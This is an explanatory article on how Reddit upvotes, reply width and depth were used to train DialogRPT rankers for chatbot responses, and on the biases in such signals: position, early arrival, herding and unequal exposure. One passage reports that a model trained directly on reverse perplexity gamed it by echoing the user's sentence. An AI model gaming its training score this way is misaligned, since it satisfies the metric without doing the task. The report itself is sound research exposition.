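# Reddit votes and replies as training signals for ranking chatbot responses, before RLHF

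## How chatbots chose a reply around 2020, and how Reddit works

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject its user brings up. Around 2020, many of these chatbots used one model to write several candidate replies, called *responses*, to the conversation so far, called the *context*. A second model scored the responses, and the chatbot sent the one with the best score. This procedure is called *reranking*.

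The reply a chatbot gives then depends heavily on the score. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) based their score on data from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down and reply to the ones that interest them. Their DialogRPT models, from Microsoft Research, predict which of two replies to the same message drew more votes or more replies of its own.

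Later chatbots are trained on judgments from a different source, people whom developers ask to compare responses. Developers use these comparisons to train a *preference model*, or reward model, which gives each response a single number, to score the preferred response higher. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they then train the language model, by trial and error, to write responses that the preference model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips a second or two long, and the software learned to act in ways they preferred. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models, using 5,000 comparisons for continuing a text in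 a given style and 60,000 for summarizing. It reached the general public in November 2022 with ChatGPT, when OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. RLHF is therefore older than DialogRPT, and "before RLHF" here means before its use in mainstream chatbots.

### Imitating human replies

The model that wrote the candidates had usually learned by imitation. DialoGPT is a good example, and DialogRPT's makers built on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, started from the design of GPT-2, a language model by OpenAI that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and trained it on 147,116,725 exchanges from Reddit, written between 2005 and 2017. The exchanges come to 1.8 billion words, about a dozen each. For a context $c$ and a human response $r$ with words $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the model computes

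$$p(r \mid c) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(r_n \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}),$$

and training adjusts it until the replies that people actually wrote get as high a probability as possible.

*Perplexity* expresses the same quantity per word, as $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability of a word. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

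This objective does not depend on whether anyone liked the reply. Zhang and colleagues filtered out web links, offensive phrases and exchanges of more than 200 words, but none of their filters used votes. Training therefore treated a comment with a thousand upvotes as no better an example than one that everyone ignored.

Imitation of this kind is well known to favor evasive replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles and asked it "what is your name". Its most probable response was "I don't know.", with an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert." and −1.58 for "My name is John." If the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are about 2.5 for "I don't know." and 4.7 for "My name is Robert."

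This did not make the model worse at imitation, because "I don't know" is common (0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data contain it) and can follow almost any question. The probability of an informative answer is split among Robert, John and every other name, so each name gets little of it. When Li and colleagues tested such a model on film dialogue, four stock phrases made up 32% of its output. In conversations about people's interests, the equivalent is "Me too!", which Gao and colleagues use as their example of a bland response to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). The same reply could follow almost any statement of enthusiasm.

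Deleting bland replies from the training data only partly solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues removed responses in which 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than a thousand times, about 1% of the data, and still saw a need to correct for blandness after the model had written its candidates.

### Scoring the candidates

The simplest score is *forward perplexity*, which measures how improbable the response is given the context. The generator already favors responses with low forward perplexity, so reranking by this score moves the bland ones back to the top.

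Li and colleagues proposed to penalize a response for being common everywhere. They subtracted the response's overall log-probability, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and Bayes' theorem turns the result into something more intuitive:

$$\log p(r \mid c) - \lambda \log p(r) = (1-\lambda)\log p(r \mid c) + \lambda \log p(c \mid r) - \lambda \log p(c).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving a mixture of the forward score and a *reverse* score, $\log p(c \mid r)$, which measures how well one could guess the context from the response alone. The reverse score is low for "I don't know", which could answer thousands of questions, and higher for "My name is Robert", which fits very few. Researchers compute it by training a second model on the same conversations with the two sides swapped. The *reverse perplexity* is the perplexity of the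 context under that second model.

The table shows how the two scores work together. The forward scores come from Li and colleagues, who gave no reverse scores for this example. The reverse scores are therefore invented, and were chosen to be plausible (perplexities of about 12 and 3).

| Response to "what is your name" | Forward score | Reverse score (invented) | Equal mixture, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
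| "I don't know." | −0.91 | −2.50 | −1.71 |
| "My name is Robert." | −1.55 | −1.20 | −1.38 |

The evasion wins on the forward score and loses on the mixture. With these values the order flips once $\lambda$ passes about one third.

Reranking became a separate step because the reverse score can be computed only for a complete response. A program can track the forward score as it builds a response word by word, but there are too many possible sentences to complete and score them all. Li and colleagues therefore generated a long list of candidates with the ordinary model and rescored the list. They also tried subtracting $\log p(r)$ during generation. Applied to the whole response, this penalized fluent language along with bland language and tended to pick ungrammatical sentences, so they restricted the penalty to the first few words. Reranking can only choose from the candidates on the list,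 and on the subtitle data these were so conservative that rescoring them helped less. Much of the later work aimed to produce more varied lists, as *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) recounts.

In Li and colleagues' test on 1,000 Twitter messages, judges preferred the reranked responses by a modest margin, but they had been told to favor specific responses over generic ones, which gave the reranked responses some advantage. Zhang and colleagues ran a more neutral test of DialoGPT. For each of 2,000 contexts, they generated 16 candidates, choosing each word at random from the ten most probable, and kept the candidate with the best reverse score. Three judges then compared it with a response from the same model without reranking. They found the reranked response more relevant in 52% of judgments and the other response more relevant in 40%. For informativeness, the figures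 were 54% and 41%.

The judges slightly preferred the reranked responses to the replies that Reddit users had written, by 48% to 43% on relevance. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the many human replies that were erratic or relied on internet jokes the judges did not know. One judge protested that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human. Real Reddit replies are therefore an unreliable standard of quality for people outside Reddit.

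Reverse perplexity can also be gamed. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train DialoGPT directly to achieve a high reverse score, the model easily fell into repeating the user's sentence, because the context can be guessed perfectly from an exact copy. The score is useful for choosing among 16 sensible candidates but fails as a goal for unrestricted training.

Another family of scores takes less computation and measures the similarity between context and response. BM25, a formula from search engines, counts shared keywords and gives rare words more weight. ConveRT, a neural model trained on Reddit, turns the context and the response into two lists of numbers and multiplies them together, so that pairs which belong together get a high product. Both methods give a low score to a reply about football when the question is about soup, but they help little in choosing between replies that are all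 about soup.

Commercial systems combined many such hand-designed signals. XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, gathered up to 400 candidates from a database of past conversations, up to 20 from a neural generator, and up to 400 from sentences in lectures and news articles. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), its ranker used four groups of features: how well the candidate fits the user's last message, how well it fits the whole conversation, whether its tone suits XiaoIce's persona and the user's mood, and, for candidates from the conversation database, how closely the original message resembles the new one. The ranker added up the outputs of many small decision trees to score each candidate, and learned how to weigh the features from 50,000 dialogues that people had labeled from 0 to 2. A reply labeled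 0 was likely to end the conversation, and one labeled 2 was likely to drive it forward. For the message "I did not pass the exam", the reply "Don't worry, try it next time" got a 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" got a 2.

A chatbot's designer wants to know which response a person would rather receive, and those labels come closer to measuring this than perplexity or keyword overlap. Perplexity and similarity indicate whether a response fits its context, but they give little help in choosing between two responses that both fit. However, it was hard to get enough labels.

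### Reddit's tree of comments and votes

Reddit opened in June 2005. It consists of *subreddits*, boards on particular subjects that users create and volunteers moderate. A user submits a post, which may be a link, a picture or text, and others comment on the post or on each other's comments. The post and its comments form a tree with the post at its root.

In a small tree like the ones Gao and colleagues draw, a post has two comments, A and B. Three people reply to A, with comments C, D and E, and someone replies to C with F. Nobody replies to B. A comment's context is the path that leads down to it, so the context of F is the post, A and C. Zhang and colleagues extracted DialoGPT's training conversations from such trees by following every path from the post to a comment without replies, so this tree would give four conversations. The fork is the valuable part for ranking, because A and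 B are two human replies to exactly the same context and readers have reacted to both.

Users react to a comment by replying or voting. Any registered user can upvote or downvote it, and its score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. A comment with 17 upvotes and 3 downvotes, for example, has a score of 14. Reddit slightly alters the scores it displays to confuse spam programs. Users also earn *karma*, a mark of their standing in the community, for their posts and comments. They don't lose karma by downvoting, whereas users of the programming site Stack Overflow lose some reputation when they downvote.

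Votes also determine what people see. Posts rise with their score and sink with age. Comments with the highest score appear first by default, as *What Is Reddit?* explains, though readers can instead sort by newest or by "controversial", which favors comments with many upvotes and many downvotes. Sorting by net score, called "Top", favors early comments because they have had longer to collect votes and because few readers scroll down to later ones. Reddit introduced a sort order called "Best" in October 2009 to correct this, and the LessWrong post *new best comment sorting system* relays Reddit's explanation of it.

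"Best" treats the votes so far as an opinion poll. If everyone voted on the comment, what share of upvotes could one be 95% sure it would at least reach? With $n$ votes, of which a share $\hat p$ are upvotes, the formula in Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4n}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote comes out at 0.68, and one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes at 0.56, so the first stands higher, although its net score is only 9 against 20. A comment with a single upvote gets 0.27 and waits near the bottom. The new order weakened the advantage of early comments. It left in place the circle in which votes determine visibility and visibility brings votes, one of several distortions that anyone who trains on this record has to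 deal with.

### A free record of reactions

By 2020 all of this was available for download. Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released an archive of 651,778,198 posts and 5,601,331,385 comments from June 2005 to April 2019 in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*. Every comment includes its text, its score, the time of writing and the identifier of the post or comment it answers, so researchers can rebuild each tree and compare replies to the same post or comment. By then Facebook and Twitter had restricted researchers' access to their data after privacy scandals, but Reddit had not. In 2023 Reddit, Twitter and TikTok changed their terms of access, and researchers lost access to much of what they had taken for granted (*Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026).

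XiaoIce's developers had already used people's reactions to train on far more data than they had labeled by hand. They used 50,000 hand-labeled dialogues for ranking text responses. For a feature that comments on users' photos, they computed ratings automatically from how often users continued the conversation after a comment, which let them train on 28 million images. Those logs belonged to Microsoft, while Reddit's votes and replies were public.

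Gao and colleagues had a second reason for using Reddit, besides cost. They argued that no single annotator can settle whether a response is engaging, because that calls for something closer to a large collective vote. Reddit users had been casting such votes for fifteen years. Gao and colleagues also recruited five judges for each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written responses, but their training set, built from just two years of Reddit, has 133 million pairs.

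## What upvotes and reply counts measure, and what distorts them

Gao and colleagues used three numbers for each Reddit comment. *Updown* is the comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. *Width* is the number of direct replies to it. *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of replies under it.

The table applies them to comments A and B in the small tree described earlier, where C, D and E reply to A and F replies to C. The vote counts come from Gao and colleagues.

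| Comment | Updown | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 − 3 = 14 | 3 (C, D and E) | 2 (C, then F) |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A scores higher on all three measures here, but a comment can also score high on one and low on another. If someone posts "What is everyone reading?" and thirty people answer without further discussion, the comment has a Width of 30 and a Depth of 1. A comment that starts a ten-message argument between two users has a Width of 1 and a Depth of 10.

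Gao and colleagues compared the measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the comments in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between Width and Depth is 0.86, partly because a comment without replies gets zero on both and a comment with any reply gets at least one on both. Updown is more weakly correlated with the other two, at 0.35 with Width and 0.33 with Depth.

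Gao and colleagues suppose that people who agree with a comment often upvote it without replying. A downvote lowers Updown, while a written objection raises Width and an answer to that objection raises Depth. A comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes has an Updown of 10, the same as a comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, but the first comment has probably drawn far more replies. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of Reddit research, describes a study in which comments that set off wide discussions tended to score lower than a model had predicted, and jokes tended to score higher.

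In a Facebook experiment, Donati and Song (2026, *The Influence of the Vocal Few*) randomly varied which comments appeared under a racial justice organization's posts, which reached about a million US users. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15 to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. The experiment measured activity on the post, whereas Width counts replies to the comment itself, but it suggests that a high reply count can mean either that people enjoyed a comment or that it annoyed them.

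All three measures also depend on how many people saw the comment, which Reddit's public record does not include. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, notes that an article with 5 votes may have had 5 viewers or 500. Exposure probably accounts for some of the correlation between votes and replies, because a comment near the top of a busy thread has more chances to receive both.

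### Unread comments and unequal audiences

*Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) reports that slightly more than half of all Reddit comments had exactly one point, which comes from the comment's author, and that only 5% had less. The distribution is *long-tailed*, meaning that most comments collect almost no points and a few collect thousands.

A score of one is hard to interpret because readers may have seen the comment and not voted, or nobody may have scrolled far enough to see it. A model that treats this score as a low rating will often learn from comments that nobody rated. Average scores are also unstable, because a few huge scores can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

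Scores also depend on the size of a board's audience. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) reports that in February 2017 r/pics had 18.4 million subscribers and r/photocritique had 36,000. A dull comment on r/pics can easily outscore a thoughtful one on r/photocritique. This distortion is the easiest to remove, by comparing only replies to the same message, as DialogRPT's training pairs do.

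### Early comments and high positions

Even among replies to the same message, the early ones do better. The blogger minimaxir (2016) compared Reddit comments' order of arrival with their final rank and found a concentration of comments that were both among the first five to arrive and among the top five in rank. Gao and colleagues found that early replies attract more votes and more replies of their own.

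A late comment may repeat a point someone has already made, which would give readers good reason to pass over it. Showing that position itself matters requires comparable items that chance put in different positions.

Stoddard studied how an article's starting page affected its votes on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers that shows 30 links per page. He selected articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes and within half an hour of submission. Their starting page then depended on the scores and ages of the other articles. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third, because few users look past the first page.

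Good material can therefore fail the first time someone posts it. In 2013 Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, studied links that had become popular on r/pics. Someone else had posted 52% of them before they became popular, the journalism site Nieman Lab reported. Gilbert considered other explanations, such as the time of day or a better title on the second attempt, though most of the reposts kept the majority of the original title's words. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, was not worried: "The truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." Gilbert's sample can't be used to test that claim, because it includes only links that eventually became popular.

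Later work looked beyond r/pics. *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (Olson, 2015) covered Reddit as a whole, and its title gives the result. Stoddard studied videos posted to r/videos in 2012. Of those that became popular there and had more than a million views on YouTube, 59% became popular the first time they were posted, and the rest needed at least one repost. Reposting therefore rescues some posts that were overlooked at first, but a comment rarely gets a second attempt because the conversation has moved on.

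Visibility affects replies as well as votes. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on 22,856 new Stack Overflow questions. Randomly chosen questions received one or two anonymous upvotes, which also moved them up in the site's rankings. Of the questions that received no artificial vote, 55.8% gained an answer within four weeks. One upvote raised that share by 8.9 percentage points, and adding a second made no detectable difference.

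Some of this gap could come from questions that disappeared during the study, since more of the surviving untreated questions had an answer at the start. But among the 18,564 questions that had no answer at the start, the gain was still 7.9 points. If Reddit works similarly, Width and Depth partly depend on luck in the first votes, so they cannot serve as an independent check on Updown.

### Votes that follow earlier votes

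A vote can influence later votes even if it does not change the item's rank, because people see the score and may vote the same way. Researchers call this *herding*.

In the best-known test, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero, so the same songs had eight separate histories. They used the choices of the participants who saw no counts to measure each song's quality.

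In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the independent listeners. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Songs at the very top of the quality scale seldom flopped and those at the very bottom seldom became hits, but the success of the rest was largely unpredictable.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. They first showed the songs in a grid in random order, so the effect came from the download counts, not display order. They then listed the songs in a column with the most downloaded at the top, as on a voting site, and success became more unequal and less predictable. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

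*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the music data and split each choice into two steps, listening to a song and then downloading it. Other people's behavior influenced which songs people listened to but had no material influence on whether they then downloaded them. If that holds elsewhere, popularity changes what people look at but not what they like. Votes used as a training signal would then be sincere but unevenly spread, and knowing how many people saw each item would be enough to correct them.

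A large experiment with comments suggests that existing votes also influence people's opinions. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month study on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. According to MIT News, an artificial upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to rate it favorably and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct it, and the two effects canceled out.

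This site listed comments by time, so the artificial vote did not change a comment's position. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the team followed the same users over time and found little sign that the artificial votes had attracted a different kind of voter. The share of upvotes within groups of users did change, so Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

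Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tried the same thing on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program randomly assigned an upvote, a downvote or no vote to each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. It recorded the scores four days later, and they subtracted the program's own vote.

| Average change in final rating | After one artificial upvote | After one artificial downvote |
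|---|---|---|
| Comments on Muchnik and colleagues' site | +25% | no lasting change |
| Reddit posts | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Reddit comments | no significant change | −37.4% |

An upvoted post was also 24.6% more likely than an untreated one to reach a score of 2,000, which on Reddit means a very large audience.

The two experiments with comments had different results on which kind of vote does lasting damage, which may be due to how sites display comments. When a site lists comments by time, readers still see those with unfairly low scores and can vote them back up. Reddit moves low-scoring comments down and by default shows only the top 200. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a long thread, one early downvote may be enough to hide a comment from the readers who would have corrected its score.

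The Reddit comment figures are also less reliable than the others. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or nothing, but the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Those differences are far too large to be chance, so either the assignment or the data collection was not random. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size.

### What the counts still reveal

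Stoddard tried to estimate how well popularity tracks quality once exposure is taken into account. Quality here means the score an article would get if every article were shown to the same number of people and nobody could see the votes so far. For about two weeks in 2014, Stoddard recorded the position and votes of articles on Hacker News and several large subreddits every ten minutes, and then fitted a model of the votes that article $i$ could expect in interval $t$:

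$$E[v_{i,t}] = \exp\left(q_i + p_{i,t} + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age}_{i,t} + \beta_{\text{score}} \log S_{i,t}\right).$$

$p_{i,t}$ represents the advantage of the article's position at that time, $S_{i,t}$ is the score that readers could see, and $q_i$ is the article's own appeal, apart from both. Stoddard tested the method on the music experiment by using the eight worlds to predict the choices of people who saw no download counts. The method predicted the songs' relative popularity well but underestimated the number of downloads.

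The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, and was 0.57 in the music experiment. Few mediocre articles became very popular and few excellent ones scored low, but articles of similar quality often ended up with very different scores.

These correlations probably overstate how closely scores track quality. The method needs a fair number of votes per article, so it leaves out articles that sank immediately, where luck may have mattered most. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in that period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard also calculated quality from the same votes that make up the score, which builds in some agreement between the two.

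GuessTheKarma, an online game, avoided the second problem by asking people who had not seen the votes. Players saw two pictures from the same subreddit, with their titles, and chose the one they preferred. They also guessed which had done better on Reddit, which made the game fun. In 2017, 2,660 players made 20,674 choices between 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair. The majority preferred the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, and in almost 90% when one picture came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half. Among pictures that had all done well, differences in score had little to do with which ones players preferred.

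Each pair included at least one picture from the top quarter of its subreddit, because test players had complained that the other pairs were too hard. For two ordinary posts, the score is probably a worse guide than the 68% figure suggests. A single player's preference matched the Reddit result only 54% of the time, so even a fairly good record of what the majority likes is a poor guide to one person's taste.

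Glenski and colleagues tested pictures, which people can judge at a glance, and many of their players came from a subreddit for web games, so the figure for replies in a conversation could be different. But the broad pattern matches the music experiment and Stoddard's estimates. Popularity rises with quality on average, and differences in score are informative mostly when they are large.

### Noise and bias

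An unreliable score may still be usable for training, depending on the kind of error it contains. *Noise* makes a comment's score too high as often as too low, whatever the comment says. *Bias* pushes the scores of a class of comments in the same direction.

Two invented examples show the difference. Suppose that, with equal exposure, readers would score an informative reply above a bland one in 70% of pairs, but pure luck decides half of all pairs. The informative reply then wins

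$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

of the time. Luck has weakened the signal, but it still points the right way, and 10,000 independent pairs are enough to measure it to within about one percentage point.

Now suppose that readers with equal exposure would prefer a careful answer to a joke in 60% of pairs. In half of all pairs, however, whichever reply came first wins, and the joke comes first 80% of the time because it is quicker to write. The careful answer now wins

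$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

of the time. The preference has reversed, and more data would only make a model more certain that jokes are better.

Noise in vote counts averages out over many comments, but not over many votes on the same comment, because later voters follow earlier ones. A thousand upvotes that follow a lucky start are not independent opinions. In Salganik and colleagues' experiment, song rankings still differed across the eight worlds despite thousands of participants. A model that learns from text is therefore better trained on many comments with a few votes each than on a few comments with many votes.

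Herding can add both noise and bias to comment scores. A first vote cast at random is noise because it is unrelated to what the comment says. But in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, early upvotes led to more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories about economics, IT or general news. A model trained on comments from all these topics could learn to favor political comments because their scores inflate more easily.

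Voters may also have different tastes from people who only read, in which case collecting more votes will not reveal what those readers like. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports more than 10 million comment views and 308,000 ratings on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied, or about three ratings per hundred views.

Websites can reduce some of these errors while people are voting. Since 2013 Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a fixed time, but this only partly removes the influence of votes, as Tausczik and Cupani point out in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. Researchers can also correct the votes afterward. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) aims to remove the effects of both position and herding. Earlier methods either corrected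 for only one or could not separate the two.

Stoddard's correction required a record of each article's position every ten minutes. The public archive of Reddit comments does not include each comment's position during voting. Gao and colleagues instead tried to limit the distortions by choosing which comments to compare.

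## Early models that predicted comment scores on Reddit

Researchers had been predicting Reddit scores for years before DialogRPT, and they faced the same distortions. Between 2013 and 2018, several groups tried to find out how much a score depends on wording and how much on when and where the text appears. The distinction matters for a chatbot because its candidate responses would all go to the same person at the same moment and differ only in wording. If wording barely affects votes, a model can't learn from votes which candidate to send.

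### The same picture under different titles

A model trained on the titles of popular pictures may associate the word "kittens" with high scores because people like the pictures of kittens, not because the word improves a title. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) avoided this problem in *What's in a name?* by studying pictures that users had posted more than once. Their data contained 132,307 posts of 16,736 pictures, or about eight posts per picture. One picture, of a bear riding Abraham Lincoln, appeared 25 times. Four of those posts had the title "'Merica!" or a variation of it, and only the second of the four did well, so the title alone can't explain that post's success.

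Lakkaraju and colleagues built a model that did not use titles. They divided each post's score by the average score in that subreddit at that time of day, and predicted this ratio from the picture's general appeal and a penalty for earlier posts of the same picture. The penalty was largest when those posts were recent and successful. They then built a second model to predict the first model's errors from the title.

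They evaluated the models with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The model without titles reached an average of 0.556 across votes and comment counts. Adding the title raised this to 0.639, while a model that used only the title reached 0.139. The title's wording therefore mattered, but much less than the picture, the subreddit and the timing combined.

They also tested their model on Reddit. For each of 85 pictures, they chose one title that the model rated highly and one that it rated poorly, and posted both versions at about the same time. The highly rated titles received 10,959 points in total and the poorly rated ones 3,438. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of the titles. Two of the posts with highly rated titles reached Reddit's front page and may account for much of the gap, and the two versions of each picture went to different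 subreddits.

Later studies of titles include *Judging a book by its cover* (2021) and *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025), which is about how Reddit users reword the titles of YouTube videos. The method of holding a picture constant while the words change does not work for comments, because a comment's words are its content.

### Ten comments in a row

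Jaech and colleagues trained a model to rank ten consecutive comments, posted within a short period in one thread, by the karma they eventually received. The comments shared a topic and were nearly the same age, but they could still answer different people. One might reply directly to the post while another belonged to a side discussion deep in the thread.

The model learned from pairs of comments to predict which had more karma. One version used only timing and the structure of the discussion. The full version could also use the author's reputation and many hand-designed measures of the text, such as its length, similarity to the post, politeness and similarity to the usual language of each subreddit. The table shows how often the comment the model ranked first had the most karma.

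| Subreddit | Random choice | Timing and structure | All features | Points gained over timing and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 19.4% | 22.1% | 27.3% | +5.2 |
| AskScience | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.3% | +3.5 |
| AskWomen | 17.6% | 24.9% | 28.0% | +3.1 |
| Politics | 18.5% | 24.7% | 26.4% | +1.7 |
| WorldNews | 15.4% | 24.5% | 23.3% | −1.2 |
| AskMen | 18.2% | 31.4% | 29.1% | −2.3 |

A random choice is right more than 10% of the time because comments often tie for first place. On average, timing and structure raised accuracy from 17.5% to 24.9%, and adding all the other features raised it only to 26.6%. In AskMen and WorldNews, these additions made the predictions worse, probably because the model had learned patterns that did not hold in new threads. Medvedev and colleagues call the overall gain marginal.

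Pairwise accuracy was also low. Given two comments from the same list, the model picked the one with more karma 59.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged only from 57.3% to 61.3% across the six subreddits. In many of these pairs, hardly anyone voted on either comment, so part of the difficulty comes from the data.

Jaech and colleagues trained separate models on clearer cases. The models distinguished comments with positive karma from those with negative karma with an average accuracy of 79.6%, but their accuracy fell to 61.7% when distinguishing high karma from middling karma. Wording seems to be more useful for predicting what a community will reject than what it will love, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to pick the best of several acceptable replies. AskScience was an exception, since the model's accuracy at spotting negative karma there was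 44.5%, worse than chance.

Jaech and colleagues found that a commenter's reputation, which a chatbot lacks, mattered little. They measured reputation as the largest number $k$ for which a user had written $k$ comments with at least $k$ karma each. The participant with the highest reputation wrote the top comment in 9.3% of AskScience threads and in less than 4% of threads elsewhere. AskScience threads had about nine comments on average, so picking a comment at random would have worked about as well.

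### A claim of much higher accuracy

*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017) reported results two to three times better than these. Its models predicted each comment's score from timing and measures of the text, and found the top comment in 41% of AskScience threads and 67% of WorldNews threads.

The two sets of results are not comparable, because Horne and colleagues ranked all the sampled comments under a post, however far apart in time, and included posts with as few as five sampled comments. Their timing-only baseline is also odd, because it never found the top comment in any of the 11 subreddits, although even random guesses would sometimes be right. The gap between that baseline and the full model therefore can't show how much the words added.

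Their comparison of 11 subreddits is more useful. Comments relevant to the post scored higher in all 11, and no other feature was so consistent. Emotional language raised scores in some subreddits and lowered them in others. Jaech and colleagues had similarly found that relevance and informative content improved the ranking in four of their six subreddits, while features such as mood improved it in some and worsened it in others.

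Another simple way to control for time was to compare two posts made at about the same time. Hessel, Lee and Mimno did this for captioned pictures in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017), and found that the picture and caption generally predicted which post would score higher better than information about the person who posted them. According to Medvedev and colleagues, the models were about as accurate as people at this task.

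### Models that could see the replies

Some researchers dropped these controls and gave the model the whole discussion. In *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf (2016) sorted comments into eight levels of karma. They put comments with a score of one or less in level 0. They then split the rest at the median, put the lower half in level 1, and kept splitting the upper half in the same way up to level 7, which contained only the few highest-scoring comments.

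Their model took in a few facts about the comment's situation: when it appeared, how deep in the thread it was, whether its author had started the thread, how many direct replies it drew, and how large and how deep the discussion under it became. From these it described each comment as a blend of eight typical situations, or *latent modes*, such as arriving at the end of a dying discussion. The model learned these modes itself. If $b_1, \dots, b_8$ are lists of numbers that represent the modes, and $a_1, \dots, a_8$ are the comment's weights on them, the comment's situation is

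$$\tilde{c} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} a_k b_k.$$

The model then computed a *gate*, a number $g$ between 0 and 1, from $\tilde{c}$. It multiplied its representation of the text by $g$ before making the prediction, so $g$ controlled how much the text counted in that situation.

In *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM* (2017), Zayats and Ostendorf used the same levels and subreddits. They adapted the LSTM, a neural network that normally reads a sequence and carries information from one step to the next, to follow the branches of a discussion, with each comment as a step. One pass carried information down from earlier comments, and a second carried it back up from the replies.

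Both studies used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the comments it is looking for and raises few false alarms. They calculated it for seven questions (is this comment at level 1 or above, at level 2 or above, and so on) and averaged the results. Guessing from the frequency of each level gives an average score between 11 and 17 out of 100.

| Subreddit | Fang and colleagues, without text | With text | Zayats and Ostendorf, without text | With text |
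|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskMen | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.8 |
| AskWomen | 51.0 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| Politics | 50.3 | 51.3 | 47.9 | 50.4 |

Adding the text raised scores by 1.0 to 2.1 points in the first study and by 1.8 to 2.7 in the second. The studies used different training data and features, so the gains are meaningful only within each study. Fang and colleagues' gate was necessary in Politics, where adding the text without it lowered the score to 49.5.

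These small gains understate the effect of a comment's text, because people reply to a comment partly because of what it says. If a good joke draws twenty replies, adding the joke's text to a model that already includes data on those replies improves its predictions less. Two of the inputs to Fang and colleagues' model, the number of direct replies and the depth of the discussion below the comment, are the quantities that DialogRPT was later trained to predict as Width and Depth.

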